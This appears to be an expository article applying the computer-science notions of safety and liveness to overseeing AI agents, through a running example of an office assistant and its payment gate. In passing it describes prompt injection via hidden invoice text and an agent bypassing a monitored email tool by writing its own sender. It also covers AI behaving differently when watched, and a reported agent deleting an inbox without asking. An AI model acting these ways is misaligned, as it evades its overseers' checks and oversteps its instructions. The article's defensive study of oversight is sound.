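# Safety and liveness tradeoffs in the oversight of powerful AI

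## Safety and liveness: what the two words mean

Computer scientists sort the requirements on a running program into two classes, safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something never happen, and a liveness property requires that something eventually happen, with no fixed deadline. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a blog post about a language for specifying software, illustrates both with the traffic lights at a crossroads. The north-south and east-west lights must never be green together (safety), and a red light must eventually turn green (liveness). Anyone who sees both lights green knows at once that the system has failed, but a driver waiting at a red light cannot tell whether it is broken or just slow.

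The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1977) introduced the distinction in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* because he wanted to prove things about programs made of several processes running at once. He wrote that a safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) traced the pair to two older notions about programs that run once and stop. Partial correctness means that the program never stops with a wrong answer, and termination means that it does stop. Few programs with several processes are supposed to stop, so he had to generalise both notions. He took the names from Petri nets, a mathematical model of concurrent systems.

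The same distinction applies to AI oversight. People responsible for an AI system want it never to do certain things and also want it to get work done. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) lists safety and liveness among the requirements for groups of cooperating AI agents.

### An assistant, an overseer and an adversary

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own, using tools to pursue particular goals. In many current agents, a large language model chooses the actions, and the tools are programs it can call, such as a mail client or a bank's payment service.

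Suppose an assistant of this kind works in the office of a small firm, where it reads incoming mail, writes replies and pays invoices from the firm's account. The manager has given it three rules. It must never make a payment the manager has not approved, it must never send the customer list outside the firm, and it must pay every invoice the manager approves.

The manager is the assistant's overseer, meaning the person, program or group with authority to check, block or stop an AI system. A program that sat between the assistant and the bank and let only approved payments through would also be an overseer. This kind of overseer is a gate, because it allows or blocks each action before it takes effect.

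Laws and standards use the word "oversight" loosely. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain that regulation confuses it with "control". They define control as operational: it works before or during an action to prevent a failure. Oversight is either a matter of policy and governance or comes after the fact, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. A manager who reads last month's bank statement exercises oversight, while the gate is a form of control. Oversight that aims at prevention needs control, because an alarm about an odd payment prevents nothing unless someone can stop the payment. They add that all oversight depends on the ability to detect failures. They call the two together "supervision". An overseer may do either job, so it matters which powers the overseer holds and when it can use them.

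An adversary is anyone or anything trying to make a guarantee fail. For the office assistant, the obvious adversary is an outsider who can write to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls for defences against "prompt injection", in which outsiders use hidden instructions to hijack agents. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to pay a different account. The model itself may also be the adversary. Casper and colleagues describe capabilities and behaviours that undermine human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

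Rules can fail even when no one is trying to break them. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, ran an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw on her real inbox. She had told it to pause and ask for confirmation first, but it deleted everything without doing so, and she had to run to the computer. The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

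### Traces and properties

Applying a rule like Yue's exactly requires a trace, which is the finite or infinite sequence of actions or states that a system produces in one run. A trace of the office might begin with the assistant reading an invoice and asking for approval, then the manager approving, then the assistant paying. The trace includes the manager's actions as well as the assistant's because the rules refer to both.

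*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) bases its definitions on traces. A trace is the infinite sequence of states in a complete run, and if the program stops, its last state is repeated forever. A property is the set of traces that comply with it. A system has the property if every trace it can produce is in that set, so a single possible non-compliant trace, however unlikely, means that the system lacks the property.

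Let Fin be the set of all finite traces and Inf the set of all infinite ones. For an infinite trace σ, σ[i] is its first i entries. The trace αβ is the finite trace α followed by the infinite trace β.

### The two definitions

P is a safety property if every violation shows at some finite point and nothing later can undo it:

For every σ in Inf, if σ ∉ P, then there is an i ≥ 0 such that σ[i]β ∉ P for every β in Inf.

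The stretch σ[i] is a bad prefix. "No payment without approval" is a safety property, and its bad prefixes end with an unapproved payment. The bank may reverse the transfer the next morning, which limits the damage, but the trace still contains an unapproved payment. Manheim and Homewood cite bank fraud as a case where correction after the fact can be good enough. A manager who is content with reversals wants a different property, "the bank eventually reverses every unapproved payment", which is a liveness property.

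P is a liveness property if any finite run so far could still go on to satisfy it:

For every α in Fin, there is a β in Inf such that αβ ∈ P.

"The assistant pays every approved invoice" fits this definition because, even if some approved invoices are unpaid at a given moment, the assistant could still pay them. Alpern and Schneider argue that no looser definition would work. If some finite run could not be continued in a way that satisfied the property, that run would itself be a bad thing that the property forbids, and the property would be partly a safety property. They also considered a stricter definition, in which a single continuation must work for every run, but rejected it because the continuation that a property requires may depend on how the run began.

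Safety and liveness differ in what we can learn by watching a system. Weeks of good behaviour in Yue's test inbox could not prove that the agent would always ask first, and one unconfirmed deletion disproved it. Observation alone cannot even disprove a liveness property because, as Lamport explains in the tutorial *Session 9 Liveness*, one would have to see the entire run, which may be infinite. Someone who knows the program may be able to infer that the good thing will never happen, but that inference rests on the program, not on the observations.

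Observation cannot establish that these properties hold, so they have to be proved, and each class needs a different kind of proof. Proving a safety property requires an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. An invariant for the gate might be that every invoice paid so far is on the list of approved ones. Proving a liveness property requires a measure of the work remaining, such as the number of approved invoices not yet paid. If that measure is a whole number that is never negative and falls with every step, it cannot fall forever, so the work gets finished. In *Lecture 8*, from a Korea University course on programming languages, Park (2026) gives both arguments for a program that adds up a list. The invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far, and the measure shrinks as the program works through the remaining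 items.

Liveness proofs usually need a further assumption. Lamport noted in 1977 that runs in which only one process ever gets a turn make no difference to safety properties, but must be excluded before proving liveness. Computer scientists call such assumptions fairness, and they come in different strengths. Suppose two assistants share a payment channel that serves one at a time. Weak fairness guarantees an assistant a turn if, from some moment on, the channel stays free for it. The first assistant may still never get in, because the second may keep seizing the channel and interrupting the time it is free. Strong fairness guarantees a turn to any assistant that finds the channel free infinitely often, so the first assistant eventually gets in if the channel keeps becoming free. Lamport sets the same comparison as an exercise, with processes competing for a lock. An automatic checker finds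 a trace in which a process waits for ever under weak fairness, while every waiting process gets in under strong fairness.

This difference matters a lot when there is an adversary. An invariant covers every step the other parties could take, so it still holds if a hostile party takes the worst one. The proof does depend on having the right list of possible steps, and a forged approval that nobody thought of would defeat it. A fairness assumption depends on somebody's cooperation, which a hostile party can refuse to give.

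### Every requirement splits into a safety part and a liveness part

Many ordinary requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "keep asking until approved, then pay". A trace complies if it consists of one or more requests, then an approval, then the payment, and then anything. If the assistant pays before the approval, or does something else immediately after it, the trace has a bad prefix. If the requests go on forever and no approval comes, the trace also violates the requirement, but it has no bad prefix.

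Alpern and Schneider proved that every property whatever is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Park gives a version of the proof that uses nothing beyond prefixes. Start from any property P and define two sets:

Safe(P) = all traces in Inf whose every finite prefix has some continuation in P.

Live(P) = P, together with all traces in Inf that lie outside Safe(P).

Safe(P) is a safety property. If σ is outside it, then some prefix of σ has no continuation in P. Every other trace with that prefix is outside Safe(P) for the same reason, so it is a bad prefix.

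Live(P) is a liveness property because every finite run α can be extended to an infinite trace in Live(P). If α can be extended to a trace in P, that trace is also in Live(P). If it can't, every infinite trace that begins with α lies outside Safe(P), and so belongs to Live(P) by definition.

It remains to show that the two sets intersect in exactly P. A trace in P belongs to Live(P) by definition. It also belongs to Safe(P), because each of its prefixes has a continuation in P, namely the rest of the trace. Conversely, suppose a trace belongs to both sets. Since it is in Live(P), it is either in P or outside Safe(P). But it is in Safe(P), so it must be in P. Hence P = Safe(P) ∩ Live(P).

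For "keep asking until approved, then pay", Safe(P) contains all the compliant traces plus the one trace in which the assistant asks for ever. Live(P) contains every trace except that one. The safety part is therefore "only ask before the approval, and pay straight after it", and the liveness part is "do not ask for ever". The more natural "a payment eventually happens" would work equally well as the liveness part, because its intersection with Safe(P) is the same. If nobody can tamper with the assistant, it can secure the safety part by itself, but the liveness part also depends on the manager, who might never answer.

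Alpern and Schneider's own proof uses topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness, and follows an idea of Gordon Plotkin's. Two traces are near each other if they agree for a long time before they differ. Lamport (2000), in *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, puts them at a distance of 1/n if they first differ at the nth state. A set is closed if it contains everything that its members come arbitrarily close to. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1, for example, do not form a closed set, because 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on come arbitrarily close to 1, which is not in the set. Adding the end points 0 and 1 makes the set closed. "Keep asking until approved, then pay" is not closed for the same reason. Compliant traces with longer and longer strings of requests come arbitrarily close to the trace of endless requests, which does not comply. Adding that endless trace gives Safe(P).

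A set is dense if it has members arbitrarily close to every point, as the fractions do on the number line. Safety properties are exactly the closed sets of traces, and liveness properties are exactly the dense ones. A set of traces that is both closed and dense contains every trace, so the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the trivial one, which rules nothing out.

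### The assistant that does nothing

An assistant that is switched off makes no unapproved payments and leaks no customer list. It also obeys every other prohibition on its own actions, because each bad prefix for such a rule ends with a forbidden action, and a system that never acts never produces one. Lamport begins his tutorial with the standard example, the rule that two processes must never be in their critical section (code that only one may run at a time) together. An algorithm in which no process ever enters the critical section satisfies this rule trivially. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties* makes a similar point about crashes, which it models as steps that change nothing, repeated for ever. Such steps cannot break an invariant, but they can prevent the system from ever reaching a good state. An idle assistant can still violate some safety properties, such as "Answer the manager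 within an hour", which has a finite bad prefix of an hour without an answer.

The example of the idle assistant shows that a prohibition does not by itself get any work done. It does not show that a gain in safety must reduce usefulness, or the reverse, because another assistant might obey the prohibition and still do all the work. With an attentive manager, one clearly could, by asking, waiting for the answer, and then paying.

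A safety property and a liveness property may or may not conflict. Leslie Lamport calls a pair that does not conflict machine closed, meaning that every finite run that obeys the safety property can be continued so that it satisfies both. A system that obeys the safety property of such a pair can never, as he puts it, "paint itself into a corner". His mailing-list post *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure* gives a pair that is not machine closed. The safety property is that a number starts at 1 or 2 and changes only by doubling, and the liveness property is that it eventually equals 17. Each is easy to satisfy alone, but no run satisfies both.

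Sometimes a safety requirement and a liveness requirement can both be met, but an action that the safety requirement allows makes the liveness requirement impossible to meet later. Suppose the bank has given the assistant one last single-use payment code, every payment needs a code, and the rent must eventually get paid. An assistant that uses the code to buy stationery has broken no prohibition, but it can no longer pay the rent. The decomposition proof shows how to prevent this, because Safe(P) and Live(P) always form a machine-closed pair. Applying the decomposition to the whole requirement gives a stricter prohibition, "never use the last code for anything except the rent", and an assistant that obeys it always has a way to pay the rent.

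Two liveness properties can also conflict with each other. "From some day on, the account stays frozen forever" and "payments go out again and again without end" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider proved that if a system has more than one state, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties.

To show that an overseer must give up safety to get liveness, or the reverse, we therefore need both the definitions and some fact about the situation that makes it impossible to have both. For example, the gate may lack the information to tell a fraudulent invoice from a genuine one, the checker may make mistakes, or messages between the manager and the assistant may get lost.

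### Harm and usefulness

The definition of a safety property doesn't mention harm. Alpern and Schneider concede that "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined, and their definitions describe only the form of a requirement. "The assistant never signs a letter in green" is a trivial safety property. So is "the assistant never alerts the manager", although enforcing it would be dangerous. An assistant that detects a fraud and never reports it does real harm, but it violates a liveness property, "every detected fraud eventually reaches the manager".

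The wording of a rule is a poor guide to whether it is a safety or a liveness property. "Make a backup before deleting any mail" sounds like a demand for a good thing, but it is a safety property, since a deletion with no earlier backup is a bad prefix. "Make a backup at some point" is a liveness property.

Research on AI agents does not always use the 1985 definitions. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define a safety property as a formula in temporal logic (a notation for statements about what happens when) that an agent's plan must satisfy. Under that definition, "the rent eventually gets paid" would count as a safety property. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* classes the avoidance of deadlock, where every party waits for another, as a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider class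 it as a safety property, because deadlock sets in at a definite point. Anyone comparing two published guarantees therefore has to check how each defines its terms.

Liveness also does not guarantee usefulness, which depends on how much of the wanted work gets done and how soon. A manager who answers every request after fifty years satisfies "every request eventually gets an answer". Lamport considers the objection that knowing a program will finish is no good if it might run for a billion years. He replies, in part, that a failure of liveness is informative, because a program that never finishes will not finish in a billion years either. He had been blunter in 2000, when he wrote that liveness is always an approximation to what one cares about, and that asking whether a real system has a liveness property is meaningless because real systems do not run forever. A proof of liveness does show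 that the design contains no endless loop.

Usefulness has to be measured instead. Dantas and colleagues favour the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly with a plan that satisfies the safety requirement. In one study they review, agents used tools to carry out transactions, and enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this result comes from a single study and needs replication. Neither figure amounts to a safety or liveness guarantee. A safety property allows no exceptions, so a gate that stops 94% of violations does not enforce one. An agent that completes fewer than 5% of its tasks may still satisfy the liveness property "some task eventually gets done".

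## Which kind of guarantee each oversight requirement is

The table below sorts eight requirements that a manager might place on the office assistant. Two are hyperproperties, which are requirements on all of a system's possible traces taken together, so nobody can check them one trace at a time.

| Requirement | Class | What would prove a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes no payment without approval | Safety | One run, up to the unapproved payment |
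| The assistant eventually obeys every stop order | Liveness | Nothing an observer could see in finite time |
| The assistant obeys every stop order within 60 seconds | Safety, if time keeps passing | One run, up to the moment the 60 seconds run out |
| The assistant takes at most three more actions after a stop order arrives | Safety | One run, up to the fourth action |
| A person answers every question the assistant sends | Liveness | Nothing an observer could see in finite time |
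| The assistant finishes the task | Liveness, if no mistake can put the task out of reach | Nothing an observer could see in finite time |
| The assistant behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching | Hyperproperty | Two runs, compared with each other |
| The chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million | Hyperproperty | The probabilities of enough runs; outcomes alone are not proof |

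### Stop orders and deadlines

"The assistant eventually obeys every stop order" has the same form as a requirement that Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call guaranteed service:

If a stop order arrives at step i, then there is a step j > i at which the assistant halts in response.

The requirement that the assistant eventually halt when ordered to is a liveness property, because every finite run has a compliant continuation. However long the assistant has ignored the order, it could still halt at the next step. The requirement is weak because it sets no deadline. If the manager orders a stop when the assistant has paid 200 of 400 invoices, the assistant can pay the other 200 before halting and still comply.

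The obvious repair is a deadline. Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind bounded response, and *Bounded Response*, a page describing it as a reusable pattern for specifications, gives the formula:

□(φ → ◊≤τ ψ)

The box means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some moment within the next τ units of time", so whenever φ happens, ψ must follow within τ. The page's example is a machine that must inform its user within 11 units of time after it detects a malfunction. For stop orders, φ is the arrival of the order, ψ is the halt, and τ might be 60 seconds.

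The deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. If a run violates the 60-second rule, then some order arrived at a time t and the assistant had not halted by t + 60. The part of the run up to just after t + 60 is a bad prefix, because every continuation of it contains the same missed deadline, even if the assistant halts in the 61st second.

This argument assumes that the clock does pass t + 60. On paper, the steps of a trace can come after half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, so that a full second never passes. The assistant never halts in that trace, yet at every step it still has time to halt. Henzinger's *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992) handles such cases by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) makes a related point by classifying a ticking clock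 as a liveness requirement. So the deadline version still relies on the clock eventually ticking, though it no longer relies on the assistant eventually obeying.

Once a stop order has a deadline, an observer can see when the assistant has broken the rule, and obeying later doesn't undo the violation. Meeting a deadline also requires assumptions about timing. Suppose a stop order takes at most 5 seconds to reach the assistant, the assistant checks for orders after every fifth action, and no action takes more than 10 seconds. Then it halts within 5 + 5 × 10 = 55 seconds. The number of actions comes from the program, and a liveness proof that counts steps will usually supply it, as *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* points out. The 5-second and 10-second limits depend on the network and the bank. If the bank's website hangs for two minutes, the assistant misses the deadline even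 though its program is correct.

Detecting a missed deadline is much easier than guaranteeing to meet one. *Revisiting Liveness Properties in the Context of Secure Systems* (Gärtner, 2002) describes a model in which every computer has a reliable clock but messages may take any length of time. A computer can always tell that a reply is late, but nobody can guarantee that replies will be on time. The strongest guarantee available is that a reply will come if the network stays stable for long enough. That condition seems easy to meet in ordinary use, where measurements on one local network found that unstable periods lasted about 340 milliseconds on average and came about 218 seconds apart. But an attacker can keep the network from staying stable by flooding it with bogus messages.

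Another option is to count actions instead of seconds. Gärtner discusses cryptographic protocols that always finish eventually but can still lose their secrets, because an adversary who controls message delivery can delay them until it has tried every possible key. The remedy, due to Cachin, Kursawe and Shoup, is to limit how much communication the honest parties can generate, with only a negligible probability of exceeding the limit.

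A stop order can similarly limit the number of actions, as in "At most three more actions after the order arrives." This rule has a bad prefix at the fourth action, regardless of the clock or the network, and an assistant that hangs does not violate it. It is better than the 60-second rule for an overseer who worries mainly about what the assistant might do after the order. It needs a careful definition of an action, because a single command can start a program that runs for a week.

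### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". Overseers must have this power "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time limit.

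Taken literally, the duty requires that at every point in every run there be some continuation in which a person presses the button and the system halts. This is not a property of single traces, because it concerns what people are able to do. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar requirement, that a program be able to terminate from every starting state, although not every run has to. No liveness property is equivalent to it, and they class it as the hyperproperty counterpart of liveness. A button that worked one time in ten would satisfy the literal reading, so it is more sensible to read the duty as requiring that the system halt whenever somebody presses the button. That is the liveness property in the second row of the table.

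The words "in a safe state" add a safety property, that the system never halts in an unsafe state. Without a deadline, the system can meet both this requirement and the requirement to halt, but a deadline can make that impossible. Suppose the order arrives when money has left one of the firm's accounts and has not yet reached another. If the bank needs two minutes to complete or reverse the transfer and the deadline is 60 seconds, the assistant must either halt late or halt in an unsafe state. Meeting the deadline and never halting in an unsafe state are both safety properties, so this conflict does not involve liveness.

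Technical standards could set the missing deadline. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that European and international standards bodies were still developing the standards that would guide testing. Testers need a deadline because no finite test can show that a system would never have stopped. With one, they can press the stop button and check whether the system halts in time.

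Paragraph 5 of the same article, on remote biometric identification, contains a clear safety property. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the payment rule with two approvers. The paragraph exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.

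As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, it was originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, and on 2 August 2027 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, and its preamble lists the late arrival of standards among the reasons. High-risk systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

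### Requirements that depend on other parties

A stop order that has reached the assistant needs nobody else's help to take effect. A question to the manager does, because only the manager can answer it. Gärtner's term for the more robust kind of requirement is self-controlled liveness. A property L is self-controlled for a participant p if:

For every α in Fin, there is a β such that αβ ∈ L and β consists only of actions of p.

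This definition adds one clause to the definition of liveness. "Halt after receiving a stop order" meets it, since the assistant can halt by itself. "A person answers every question" does not, because it depends on someone else, as do most tasks that involve a bank or a supplier. Gärtner proposes the distinction to specify what a system should still achieve under attack. An adversary who blocks every message can prevent all progress that depends on other parties, but a server can still shut itself down in a safe state.

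"The assistant finishes the task" is a liveness property only if the assistant can still finish after any mistake. If it can delete the only copy of a ledger it needs, the requirement also has a safety part, just as the requirement to pay the rent did when only one payment code was left.

A requirement that looks like a prohibition can also turn out to be a liveness property when components can fail. Charron-Bost, Toueg and Basu (2000) observed this of some properties commonly believed to be safety properties, and they proposed refined definitions to avoid this counterintuitive result.

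Agreement between overseers shows how such a change can happen. *Assurance of Distributed Algorithms and Systems* (2020) lists agreement among nonfaulty processes as a safety property, as is usual. For example, two approval programs, either of which may crash, might be subject to the rule "two nonfaulty programs never give different verdicts on the same invoice". Suppose one approves an invoice and the other rejects it. If "nonfaulty" means "never crashes during the whole run", this disagreement is not a bad prefix, because one of the programs could still crash later. That program would then count as faulty, and the run would comply with the rule. Every finite run has a compliant continuation of this kind, so the rule is a liveness property, and no disagreement proves a violation.

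Gärtner avoids the problem by stating the requirement without the exemption: if two processes choose a value, they choose the same one. Only the liveness requirement, that every process eventually choose, exempts the processes that crash. In AI oversight, promises such as "a properly functioning gate never lets an unapproved payment through" deserve suspicion for the same reason. If a gate can count as not properly functioning because it breaks down later, the promise excludes no finite run. "No gate lets an unapproved payment through before it has failed" is a safety property, as long as the trace records when each gate fails.

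### Behaving the same when nobody is watching

An AI that behaved well only when watched would pass every inspection, so an overseer has good reason to require that an AI behave the same whether or not it is watched. Yet no set of traces expresses this requirement. Consider an honest assistant that reports every overpayment and a silent one that never reports any. Each behaves the same watched and unwatched, so the set would have to contain all the traces of both. But then an assistant that reports overpayments only when watched would also pass, because its watched traces could all have come from the honest assistant and its unwatched traces from the silent one.

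Clarkson and Schneider introduced hyperproperties to express requirements like this. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by the set of all its traces. One of their main examples is noninterference, a secrecy policy under which the commands of users with high clearance don't affect what users with low clearance can see. In the oversight case, the presence of an observer corresponds to the secret command, and the assistant's actions to what the users with low clearance see.

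A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty if every violation can be shown by a finite set of finite traces that no compliant system could produce together. This set replaces the bad prefix used for ordinary safety properties. If k traces are always enough, the hyperproperty is k-safety. For an assistant whose actions depend only on its inputs, "the same watched or unwatched" is 2-safety, because two runs show a violation if their inputs differ only in the signs of observation and their actions differ. A single run can't show whether the assistant meets this requirement, because a consistent assistant and one that behaves differently when watched could both produce it.

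Recording an unwatched run involves watching it, so in practice evaluators have to compare runs that contain signs of observation with runs meant to contain none the assistant can detect. If they find no difference, it may only be because the assistant noticed the recording in both.

A proof avoids that problem. Clarkson and Schneider show that any k-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies run side by side. To apply this to the assistant, one would pair two copies, give both the same mail but only one the signal that someone is watching, and look for an invariant which guarantees that they never act differently. This requires access to the program and covers only the signals included in the model of the program.

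If the assistant chooses its words partly at random, even two watched runs will differ, so a harmless system would fail a strict comparison. A looser requirement is that the assistant can do the same things when watched as when unwatched. Clarkson and Schneider classify possibilistic requirements like this one as hyperliveness. No finite collection of runs can refute them, because a behaviour's missing counterpart might appear in the next run. Removing behaviours from a system can also break the looser requirement. An assistant that reports or stays silent at random, watched or not, satisfies it, but removing some of its behaviours can leave only "report when watched, stay silent otherwise". Removing behaviours never breaks a trace property or a hypersafety property, so a restriction that preserves the payment rule may still break the looser requirement.

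The natural requirement for a randomised assistant is that each course of action has the same probability in both conditions. Clarkson and Schneider find that an equivalent requirement for secrecy is hypersafety when the system has finitely many states, but may not be when it has infinitely many.

### The chance of a catastrophe

"No catastrophe ever happens" is a safety property, while "the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million" concerns all the possible runs and their probabilities. Clarkson and Schneider describe an encoding in which each trace records the probability of every step. The chance of a catastrophe from a given starting state is the sum of the probabilities of all the finite runs that end in a first catastrophe. If that sum exceeds one in a million, the sum over some finite set of those runs also exceeds it, and no compliant system could contain the whole set.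 The requirement is therefore hypersafety for systems encoded this way, although no fixed number of runs is enough to show every violation.

An overseer of an actual AI can observe the outcomes of its runs but not their probabilities. Three catastrophes in three independent runs would be overwhelming evidence against the bound of 10⁻⁶ per run, but they would not logically refute it, because a system that just met the bound would still produce them with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Clarkson and Schneider classify a comparable requirement, that a system refresh its secret keys on time with high probability, as hyperliveness.

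It takes many test runs to show that a catastrophe is rare. If the true chance were one in a million per run, the probability of n independent runs without a catastrophe would be (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about three million. Testers would therefore need about three million runs without a catastrophe to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in a million. Even then, the bound applies only to conditions like those of the test, and an adversary who chooses the inputs can make the one-in-a-million case happen every time.

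### Degrees of harm

An unapproved payment of one euro violates the payment rule just as much as an unapproved payment of a million. Once the rule has been violated, later payments don't change the verdict. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç) replaces this yes-or-no verdict with a score. A quantitative property Φ assigns each trace f a value Φ(f), where higher is better.

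They explain the idea with an imaginary "ghost monitor", which watches a run and keeps track of every final score that is still possible. For scores on an ordinary number scale, Φ is safe if:

For every trace f and every value v > Φ(f), there is a prefix s of f such that the supremum of the scores of all continuations of s is below v.

A property Φ that assigns each trace a score is safe if the monitor can refute every overestimate of the score after finitely many steps. Φ is live if, for every trace that scores below the maximum, there is an overestimate the monitor can never refute. When the only possible scores are pass and fail, these definitions reduce to the ordinary definitions of safety and liveness.

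In the office example, let the score be minus the total in euros that the assistant has paid out without approval. Once that total reaches €500, no continuation can score better than −500, so the claim "the total will stay within €400" fails at a definite moment. This score is safe, and it distinguishes a small loss from a ruinous one. A gate that cannot prevent every unapproved payment might still guarantee a limit on the total.

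Delays work in the same way if the score depends on the longest wait for an answer. The longest wait so far can only grow, and the first answer that takes over an hour refutes the claim that none will. But Henzinger and colleagues show that no finite observation can refute a claim that the long-run average wait is at least, or at most, a given figure. The average can be infinite even if a person answers every question. If the waits are one hour, two hours, three hours and so on, the average of the first n is (n + 1)/2 hours, which grows without limit.

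Henzinger and colleagues also prove a counterpart of Alpern and Schneider's decomposition, in which every quantitative property is the minimum, on each trace, of a safe property and a live one. They also define a weaker form of safety. A property is α-safe if the monitor eventually refutes every estimate that is too high by at least α, though it may never refute smaller overestimates. Suppose the bank refunds unapproved payments, but never more than €100 in total. The firm's final net loss is then not a safe score, because a refund may still come. But it is α-safe with α = 100, since future refunds can improve the final figure by at most €100. If the bank sets no limit on refunds, no such α exists, because a loss of any size might still be refunded.

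## What blocking an agent's actions can and cannot guarantee

Suppose the manager's gate can always determine correctly whether a step the assistant proposes would break a rule. This is realistic for "no payment without approval", because a program can check the invoice against a list of approved ones. It is less realistic for "never send the customer list outside the firm", since the assistant could paraphrase the list or hide it in an attachment. Even a perfectly accurate gate can enforce only some requirements by blocking steps, and it may have to block some permitted work too.

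### Monitors that can only halt a program

Fred Schneider, who helped define liveness in 1985, later studied the simplest kind of overseer. *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a monitor that watches a program's steps one at a time and halts the program if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. The monitor's decision can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or might have done instead.

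Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It observes a single run, so it cannot enforce a hyperproperty such as "behave the same whether or not anyone is watching". It also cannot let a run violate the policy temporarily and rely on a later step to correct the violation, because the program might stop before that step. If it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Any policy that can be enforced within these three limits is a safety property.

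One of Schneider's examples is a seller who must serve any customer who has paid. The monitor can halt a seller who takes the money and then does something other than serve the customer. But it cannot make the seller serve anyone, and a seller who takes the money and then does nothing breaks no rule the monitor can enforce.

The result also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with it. A rule against sending messages after reading a certain file works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message. This is hard to ensure when an AI agent can write and run code. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that such an agent could write its own function for sending email and so bypass the email tool that the overseer controls.

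### Holding actions back

A monitor can do more if it can delay actions. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, including actions they suppressed earlier. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that it never lets a violation through, and transparent, meaning that it never blocks or alters behaviour that complies with the rules. A monitor that blocks everything is sound for most prohibitions, but it is not transparent.

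On finite runs, an edit automaton can enforce any property. It holds back actions until the run so far complies, then releases them together. If the run never complies again, the held actions never take effect. In one example, customers at a market take apples and pay for them, in either order. The automaton releases the taking and the paying as a single transaction, so nobody gets apples without paying.

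*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the method to runs that never end. For these runs, it works for what the paper calls renewal properties. An infinite trace satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, so on a compliant run the automaton can repeatedly release the actions it has held back. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

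"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a renewal property but not a safety property. An edit automaton enforces it by holding each payment until the assistant proposes its confirmation, then releasing both. If the assistant never proposes one, the payment never leaves the firm.

Holding an action works only if the assistant can carry on without its result. If the assistant needs the bank's receipt number to write the confirmation, and the monitor holds the payment until the confirmation is written, neither can go ahead. Ligatti and colleagues recognised that many interactive programs need the result of each action before they can continue. For these programs they defined a stricter kind of enforcement, in which the monitor must let each action of a compliant run through before it processes the next. They proved that under this requirement, even an edit automaton can enforce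 only safety properties if the program may propose any sequence of actions.

### Ray's theorem

AI agents that use tools usually need this stricter kind of enforcement, and many of their actions are irreversible. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) worked out exactly which policies a gate can enforce under these conditions. The gate must decide whether to allow each action before the agent proposes the next, using the actions carried out so far and, if necessary, a fixed set of yes-or-no facts that are always correct. A blocked action has no effect, and the agent can then propose another.

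A good prefix is a finite run that contains no bad prefix. The theorem, in its general form, applies to any policy P that at least one trace satisfies:

A gate can be both sound and transparent for P if and only if P is a safety property and a program can decide whether any given finite run is a good prefix.

Here, a gate is sound if it meets two conditions. Every infinite trace it lets through must satisfy P. If it eventually blocks all further actions, the finite trace it has let through must be a good prefix for P.

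For the first direction, suppose that P is a safety property and that a program can recognise its good prefixes. The gate keeps a record of the actions carried out so far. When the agent proposes another, the gate allows it if the record plus the new action is a good prefix, and blocks it otherwise. This gate is sound because the record is always a good prefix, and a trace can violate a safety property only by having a bad prefix. It is transparent because every prefix of a compliant trace is good, so the gate never blocks an action in such a trace.

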